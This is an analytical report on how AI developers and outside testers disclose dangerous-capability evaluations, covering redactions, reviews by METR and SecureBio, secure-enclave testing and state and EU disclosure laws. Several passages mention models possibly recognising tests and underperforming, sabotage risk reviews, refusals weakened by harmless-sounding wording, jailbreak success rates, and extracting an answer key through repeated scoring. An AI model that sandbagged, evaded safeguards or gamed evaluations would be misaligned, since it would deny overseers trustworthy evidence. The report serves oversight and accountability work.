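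Some omissions probably have more mundane causes. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought to include certain details, and that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues describe several teams working on one report under intense time pressure. A checklist helps when developers forget details or are rushed, but not when a company would rather keep the information from its rivals. If developers gave a reason for each omission, readers could tell these cases apart.

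### From scores to verdicts

Developers can publish many test results without explaining how they reached their conclusion. In spring 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI thought the fourth was nearly saturated. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 just below the High threshold rather than above it.

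Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the main obstacles to making a weapon. The only supporting results it shared were from six multiple-choice tests, and it didn't say what scores would have changed its conclusion. In discussing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. It later used the test again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

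Critics seem right that these conclusions lacked support in the published reports. The conclusions may still have been correct, since the companies may have had unpublished evidence. But readers had to trust the company on the most important step in getting from the scores to the conclusions.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers state before testing which results would change their verdict on a model's risk, and register this publicly or with a credible outside body. Their hypothetical example lists five conditions, including expert-level scores on at least two benchmarks and a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success rate. If any three are met, the model moves to a higher risk level. In the example, the developer shares the list with the British and American government institutes before testing.

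Developers reasonably object that a fixed rule could force a bad decision, because the science is young and results can conflict unexpectedly. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. Developers could still depart from it, but would have to explain why.

OpenAI's report on Astra only partly explains how test results determine which safeguards the model needs. Readers can follow the argument that Astra doesn't need Critical safeguards because it passed none of the four Critical thresholds. For the High level, OpenAI says that Astra passed three of four thresholds, but doesn't say whether passing two would have been enough to require High safeguards. That could soon matter, because OpenAI may retire two of the three tests that Astra passed.

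An account of the reasoning should also address other explanations for the scores. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests and slightly better, overall, on the Critical-level ones. He worries that the model may recognise tests and hold back, and he doubts, without being confident, that it deserves a Critical rating in biology. A lower score could also come from more refusals or from chance, and readers can rule these out only if the developer publishes refusal rates and margins of error.

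### Telling attackers which model to use

A harmless-looking score might still help an attacker choose a model. Someone who can't judge virology advice could look up which system did best on a virology test and start there. Publishing results on a route to harm could also draw attention to that route, which is part of what McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. Details that are harmless separately could reveal more together, for instance if a threat description identifies the difficult step and a sample question shows what help with it looks like.

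How useful a score would be to an attacker depends on how people can access the model. OpenAI takes its Critical-level scores partly from a helpful-only version that the public can't use, while an attacker would face the released version's refusals and filters. Publishing scores for downloadable models is riskier because users can often remove their safeguards. An attacker could use Reflection's comparison of 13 such models on a molecular biology test to choose one.

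Attackers can compare models by trying them or by looking at public rankings for general science, which probably put the models in a similar order to the dangerous-capability scores. Routinely withholding every score would be hard to justify, because it would deprive researchers and governments of evidence and delay an attacker by perhaps a few days. A developer with an unusually worrying result could delay publishing the exact figure, or say only that the model is above the threshold, and give the figure to a government institute.

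A working method of getting past a model's safeguards would be much more useful to an attacker than a score, but a short delay in publishing it can remove most of the danger. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, unlike previous models tested in the same way. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account of the problem on December 2, when attackers could no longer use the weakness it described.

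## Letting outsiders check a test the public cannot see

SecureBio could warn OpenAI about the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had let it test the model before release. Outsiders can also inspect a developer's own test, or read the developer's whole argument without redactions. These checks need different kinds of access and catch different mistakes.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
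|---|---|---|---|
| Run a separate private test | The model, preferably in a helpful-only version | Abilities that the developer's tests overlooked, and training aimed at the developer's own questions | Bad reasoning between the scores and the verdict |
| Inspect the developer's test | Questions, answer key and records of the model's attempts | Wrong answers, broken tasks, poor elicitation and miscounted results | Dangers that the test doesn't cover |
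| Review the unredacted argument | The full report, and staff who will answer questions | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, and redactions that hide something important | Facts that the company doesn't know or doesn't reveal |

### Running a separate test

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It gave the later version four sets of written questions. The model scored between 52% and 65% on each and beat almost every expert who had taken them. SecureBio also set computer-based tasks, such as designing DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and writing code for a laboratory robot. The model beat the median expert on these but set no records.

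Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions by hand. In one exchange, the later version was given a description of a research project's samples and aim, and it proposed experiments much like those in a real, unpublished follow-up study. This was a small private test, though it had no fixed marking scheme. The scientists also found that harmless-sounding wording could weaken refusals, which multiple-choice questions would probably have missed.

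However, two of the scientists had trouble judging the model's knowledge of their own fields because it kept refusing to answer. OpenAI removed that obstacle for GPT-5.6 Sol by supplying a helpful-only version. SecureBio's experts concluded that Sol gave specialists meaningful help with tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses, although a person still had to supply the judgement.

Testers who work before release also have to trust the developer about which version they are testing. SecureBio got its main results for Sol from a version that OpenAI described as representative of the one it would launch. Testing again after release partly addresses this problem. After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group, SecureBio tested its safeguards and found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. Sol responded correctly to 99% of the harmless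 ones.

Government institutes do similar work. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, since renamed CAISI, published joint results from testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The model succeeded at 36% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best earlier model tested. OpenAI later gave AISI closer access to its safeguards against biological misuse, including unreleased prototypes. In September 2025, OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

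A tester's own secret questions also guard against training to the test. A developer's staff know what is on its own test and could raise or lower the score, deliberately or not, without changing the model's underlying ability. They can't tailor the model to questions they have never seen. This protection is strongest the first time the tester uses the questions, because using them sends them through the developer's computers. It is lost if the developer already has a copy. OpenAI and SecureBio both used SecureBio's questions to test Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, and they got similar scores. This suggests that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it doesn't rule out that someone had trained Astra on the test.

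Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, applies this approach to many developers at once. It keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes the scores. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models and used 17 benchmarks. Two of these measure how often attempts to bypass a model's safeguards obtain help with chemical or biological weapons. The success rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. Those for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

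These scores measure how well the safeguards hold, not what the model could do without them, so a very capable model can score well. They also describe single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure could be lower if some requests almost always fail. Readers can compare models on the tracker because Gray Swan runs the tests itself, but they can't check whether its questions are realistic or its marking is correct.

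### Inspecting the developer's test

A separate test can't establish whether the developer's own test works. For that, somebody has to look at the questions and the answer key, though not necessarily all of them. If d of a test's N answers are wrong and an inspector checks s questions at random, the chance of including at least one wrong answer is

1 − C(N − d, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose that six answers in a set of 60 are wrong, about the size of OpenAI's Gryphon set. An inspector who checked 15 questions would have an 84% chance of coming across at least one of the six, and would never see the other 45 questions. The inspector still has to recognise the mistake, which in virology requires a specialist.

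When an independent body vouches for hazardous details under the STREAM standard, its statement would be more useful if it included the sample size and the number of errors.

Inspection can find mistakes in simple evidence too. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and used a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 to support the claim. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Readers of the published summary could have guessed some of these weaknesses, but probably not the miscount.

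### Restoring the redacted passages

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The same procedure would work for any report that relies on hidden evidence, including one on weapons.

The first review was a pilot in 2025. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its report on Claude Opus 4 if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR saw everything that Anthropic had removed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also lists an internal critique of the report, sample data from Anthropic's tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold. METR interviewed key employees, sent Anthropic a checklist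 of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered topics such as training methods and how training data was filtered. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers know that nothing is missing elsewhere.

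Only two of the hidden facts mattered to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic described the kind of information it had given METR, so readers knew which part of the argument depended on the hidden facts, though they still couldn't check them.

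Anthropic also revised its argument in response to the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic fixed more issues than the difference between these counts, because some issues in the published version were new. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice if the model was reasoning about harmful goals, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

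*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, welcomes this arrangement as a good answer to people who worry that developers might lie about their testing. The arrangement helps because a false story is harder to keep consistent through interviews and follow-up questions. But METR still relied mainly on documents and answers from Anthropic. The pilot was also an easy case for openness. Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would have required such a report, so a bad review would not have blocked anything.

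Anthropic kept much the same arrangement for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that the public could not and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the sabotage report.

METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which included the staff survey. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected revision. It advises people to read the review of the original. This is sensible because a corrected report no longer shows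 how weak Anthropic's case was when the company first relied on it.

Marking a redaction doesn't always reveal much. The contents page of Anthropic's February report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure that any reviewer of its February report would have struggled to find. The Next Web reports that the filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. The gap lasted 11 months and covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic searched the records and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered these platforms in the February report, and it has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low"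 to "low".

METR's review of that report covered automated research, not weapons. Even a reviewer of the weapons section could not have read about the gap there, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it. The reviewer would have had the best chance of finding it by asking Anthropic to list every way people could access its models and show that the filters worked on each. METR's 2025 checklist had a similar purpose, since it required the company to confirm assumptions on which the argument depended.

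Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review part of the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said two other criticisms deserved more attention than it had time to give them, but it left the incident out.

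The model acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since it was reviewing its own developer's assessment of Claude models. It had unusually broad access to internal records and seems to have used that access to find a real omission. But the public knows only that the incident happened and that Claude considered it important. An outside reviewer could have asked METR's questions about the incident, especially whether the missing facts would change the conclusion about risk.

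Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so for the August one. thezvi, who found that report more candid than he had expected, thinks the Trust should use this power at least for the next one. The fully redacted incident strengthens his case, because only someone who has seen the redacted text can assess it.

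Under its policy, Anthropic plans to have at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outsider review its risk reports once its models can automate research to a specified degree. Below that level, outside review remains an aim.

### Classified tests

For nuclear weapons, the developer may not be allowed to see the test either. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear warheads, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to assess the company's models. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it ran no tests of its own for nuclear risks and did not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information.

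This makes it very difficult to train to the test. It also means Anthropic can't check the questions for mistakes and may not learn why a model scored as it did.

The one visible result of this work is a filter meant to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had developed the filter with NNSA and that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests. The public therefore knows that people with the right clearance examined the models and that the work produced a safeguard. But the filter's accuracy doesn't show how much weapons knowledge a model has, what result would alarm NNSA or whether any model has come close to that result.

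NNSA or Anthropic could probably make some of this public without revealing anything about weapons. They could state which version the agency tested, when it did so, and whether Anthropic adopted every safeguard the agency recommended. Anyone who distrusts both organizations would still have no way to check these statements.

### Money, access and the right to publish

The best-known case of a tester failing to disclose its ties to a developer involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

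Critics complained in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

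Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI's figure was for a different version of the model, apparently with more computing power, and the two sets of problems were not identical. The damage came from the secrecy, because readers had taken FrontierMath for an independent private test and then learned that the company with the highest score had paid for it and could read the answers.

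Epoch's main remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. A much lower score on those problems than on the rest would suggest that a model had benefited from seeing answers. However, a comparison using only 50 withheld solutions can detect only a large effect. If a model scored about 25% on 250 problems with shared solutions, its score on the 50 with withheld solutions would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

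People suspected that FrontierMath's sponsor wanted a high score. A developer sponsoring a test of dangerous capabilities might instead want a low score, and could benefit by choosing a tester who doesn't try very hard.

Testers can depend on developers for more than payment. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in its relationship with the companies it scores. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises pre-release testing to developers, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". This interest doesn't make Gray Swan's scores wrong, and the company publishes a policy on independence, but it could lose a customer by giving a harsh score.

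Developers also decide how long testers have with a model. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 was enough for automated tests, but its three scientists had 22 hours between them, or about one working day each. A review can also come too late to affect a release. Anthropic planned to publish its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model, and METR's review appeared in March, a month after the first version of the report. The review's findings could improve the next report or lead to new safeguards, but could not delay that launch.

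The right to publish may matter most. SecureBio kept control of its methods when it tested Sol, while taking OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance from the model. Control over methods does not guarantee that a tester can publish an unwelcome result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

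METR calls the terms of its 2026 pilot with several developers a meaningful improvement, but admits they did not provide robust accountability. A company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

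If a company withdraws from a study without readers being told, the report can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join a study and three have a serious problem. If two of those three withdraw, the tester reports a problem at one company out of eight. METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, because they help readers judge how far to trust the results. A tester could reduce the problem by naming every participant at the start, so that readers would notice if a company were missing from the results.

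### Keeping both the test and the model secret

A tester who sends questions to a developer may lose control of them, and a developer who hands over a model may lose something worth billions of dollars. Secure hardware might let them work together without either taking that risk. It uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test would take four steps:

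1. The tester and the developer agree on a program that puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases only the score. Both can read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it, which proves that nobody has changed the code.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint, then sends its encrypted model or questions to the enclave, along with a key that only the enclave can use.
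4. The program runs, releases the score and deletes everything else.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI. The trial showed that the procedure could work, and it put no real secrets at risk because it used an old public model and public biology questions as stand-ins. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. Neither trial combined a leading company's most capable model with a truly hazardous test.

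Larger models are harder to test this way because they run on many processors, all of which must be protected. A test in which the model uses the web or laboratory software also needs outside connections, which could leak information. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, so the two sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the agreed code.

A developer that can run the test often enough can work out the answer key from the scores alone. On a test of 60 questions with four options each, it could submit a simple program that always chooses the first option, then change one answer at a time and see how the score changes. At most two changes would identify the right option for each question, so 121 runs would reveal the whole key. The developer would not know what the questions were, but it could build a program that got any score the developer chose.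 The enclave should therefore limit the number of runs and round the scores.

Releasing only the score also hides the evidence that evaluators need most, such as signs that a model refused a question, found a leaked answer or failed because a task was broken. The two sides could let a trusted inspector read some transcripts inside the enclave, or have another AI model look for these problems and report only how many it found. But an inspector would mean that at least one person again sees the secrets, and both sides would have to trust an AI reviewer that can make mistakes.

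## Meeting legal duties to disclose

Most of the outside checks described so far happened because a developer agreed to them. The European Union and three American states now legally require some disclosure, but only for the most powerful models. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

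The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into detailed commitments that developers can choose to sign. CSET says regulators will assume that a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, but the Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

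*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. New York's rules on redaction and record-keeping are therefore probably close to California's, but a developer should check New York's amended statute before relying on that.

| Question | EU (AI Act and Code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | Illinois (SB 315) |
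|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer report about its tests? | All relevant results, how it ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | Summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A transparency report, probably much like California's | Summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, plus a yearly audit report from 2028 |
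| Who sees the full version? | The EU's AI Office | Nobody outside as a matter of routine | Probably nobody outside as a matter of routine | The independent auditor |
| What may it withhold from the public? | Details that would weaken safeguards or security, and sensitive commercial information | What it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Probably the same as in California | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
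| Must it explain a redaction? | The Code doesn't require it | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Probably | Probably |
| How long must it keep records? | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Five years for redacted information | Probably five years for redacted information | For the full audit report, as long as the model is in use plus five years |
| What is the largest penalty? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Civil fines, lower than first proposed | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

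### How the regimes differ

Developers disclose the most to European regulators. A developer that has signed the Code must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. The developer can remove passages from this version only if national-security law requires it, even if they are hazardous or commercially valuable. That exception could matter for classified nuclear tests of AI models, since an American developer might not be free to show the AI Office even the little it had learned from them.

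The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. When graders applied the STREAM standard to three companies' public reports in 2025, none contained such a specific statement. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends its reasons immediately. Regulators may therefore first see the detailed results three weeks after customers start using the model.

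The public is entitled to much less. Samwald and colleagues require developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and don't require them to mark what they removed.

The Code also helps outside testers. A developer must have independent experts evaluate the model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while SecureBio had a week to test GPT-5.5. The developer may not store or analyse the testers' questions and the model's answers without the testers' permission. Owners of private tests would otherwise have to negotiate this protection themselves.

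California relies mainly on what the developer publishes. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments and results, in a system card if they choose, before or when they release a model. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, much as Anthropic had voluntarily marked the redactions in its pilot sabotage report. It must also keep the redacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone.

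California's legislators had considered stricter rules. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law has no audit requirement. A later analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved assessments of models used inside a company from public reports to confidential filings.

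New York's law changed after the governor first signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version that required yearly independent audits and let two state agencies obtain developers' unredacted safety protocols. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the governor had approved the law on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that it omits the audits. Summaries from December 2025 may therefore describe duties that no longer exist. The details may change again, because *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write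 further rules.

Illinois kept the audit requirement, which takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor might still go easy on a client in the hope of being rehired. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the developer must publish the auditor's report, with any redactions, within 30 days and send the redacted version to the state.

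Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. That may overstate the change for dangerous-capability tests. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework. If a developer commits only to a weak test in its framework, it could run that test and pass the audit.

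The penalties also differ greatly in size. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size, so damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

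### A worrying score under two laws

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU's Code keeps a private set of 100 short-answer questions about unpublished know-how for working with viruses in the laboratory. Its new model scores 70%, while a strong human expert scores 40%. The developer wants to release the model in Europe and California.

The Code requires the developer to first decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before release. The AI Office then receives the scores and a description of how the developer built, ran and marked the test. It also receives five randomly selected questions with the model's answers, so that the developer cannot send only the most harmless or impressive ones.

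Five samples are enough to show the format but will often miss mistakes. If the answers to ten of the 100 questions were wrong, five random questions would include at least one of them only 42% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 25 the chance would be 95%. The Code doesn't list the answer key among the samples, but the Commission could probably demand it. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply.

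No auditor has to check this private virology test. Outside evaluators test the model itself, and the developer should give them its own test sets and past results where appropriate, so they may see the private questions. Any report they write goes to the AI Office along with the developer's own report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public might learn only that the model beat experts on a private virology test and that the developer added filters in response.

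The developer could publish much the same sentence in California, where the law requires only a summary. A developer that blacks out the score in a fuller account must explain the redaction, but one that leaves the score out from the start may have no redaction to explain.

The law limits such omissions mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called the biological risk low without mentioning the 70% score might violate this ban, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The score matters because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon, but excludes information that people can get in similar form from public sources. A model that beats experts on unpublished know-how might provide such assistance, although the developer could still argue that a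 written test is weak evidence of what help the model would give in practice.

California's regulators would not routinely receive the test or the full results. The developer normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of the risks from its internal use of its models, and this summary might mention the score. The law does not require an auditor. An employee responsible for assessing these risks could report a misleading summary to the state's Attorney General, and the law forbids the company from retaliating. Such a report may be the most likely way for the state to learn that a summary was misleading. If the developer is also subject to Illinois's law, an auditor there could examine the evidence starting in 2028.

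### What regulators have asked for

Until recently, European officials had little access to the models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Officials now have stronger powers. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code.

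The Commission has also started to demand information. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a news agency report from October 9, says the Commission sent binding requests to more than 30 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The requests concern security risks and possible copyright violations, and they followed cyberattacks that models had carried out during tests. The report doesn't mention private questions or answer keys, and no regulator appears to have publicly confirmed asking for them. The Commission hasn't published its requests, so it may have asked for this material confidentially.

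A test that goes wrong can also trigger a duty to report. Developers that follow the EU's Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. California allows 15 days, but most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or enormous damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have to be reported there only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Incidents in tests designed to elicit such deception are exempt, though it is debatable whether a hacking test qualifies.

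The US federal government also planned to test leading models. Constantin reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, and that standards might appear within days. By late 2026, there seems to have been no public account of whether the agencies met the deadline, though they may have, since a classified process need not leave much public trace. But a developer can't cite a standard it hasn't seen to show the public that its private tests are good enough.

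### Trade secrets and new places to leak

Critics have good reason to worry that companies will use trade secrecy to hide weak tests. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, so a developer has a plausible excuse to redact the details that would show it hadn't tried very hard. In California, nobody outside the company would normally read the redacted passage. The required explanation still helps, because if a developer writes that it withheld its prompts and number of attempts as trade secrets, readers at least know which part of the result to doubt. The developer would have more trouble justifying the removal of the number of experts or the margin of error.

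Andrea Martinez points out in a law review article that developers often license other companies' information under confidentiality agreements, while California's right to redact covers only published documents. A developer using a licensed test might therefore have to keep the test confidential under its contract with the owner, but have no clear right to redact what it files with the state. This conflict should be rare, because the state receives only summaries, which the law exempts from public-records requests.

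Sending hazardous material to regulators creates more opportunities for it to leak. In the earlier illustration, five holders of a test had a 37% chance of at least one leak over three years. Adding a regulator and an auditor, each as likely to leak it as the others, would raise this to 47%. The EU's rules create the most obvious risk, because the AI Office receives real questions from every relevant test and could become a single target for anyone who wants several companies' material. EU law requires officials to keep the information confidential, but this doesn't protect it from hackers. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would secure access to the models, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

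These worries mostly concern different parts of a test. Regulators can detect many weak tests from the method, which is usually harmless to share, so they have little reason to let developers withhold it as a trade secret. The questions and answers are more dangerous, but an inspector can read them at the developer's offices without taking a copy. The EU's Code seems to allow this, because it requires "access" to the report and lets the AI Office choose a secure channel. Illinois has a partly similar arrangement, in which the auditor can see the unredacted material and state agencies receive the redacted report.

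California has the larger gap. The state could narrow it without collecting hazardous material by letting an official go to the company, read the redacted passages about methods, and comment on them publicly, as METR did for Anthropic.
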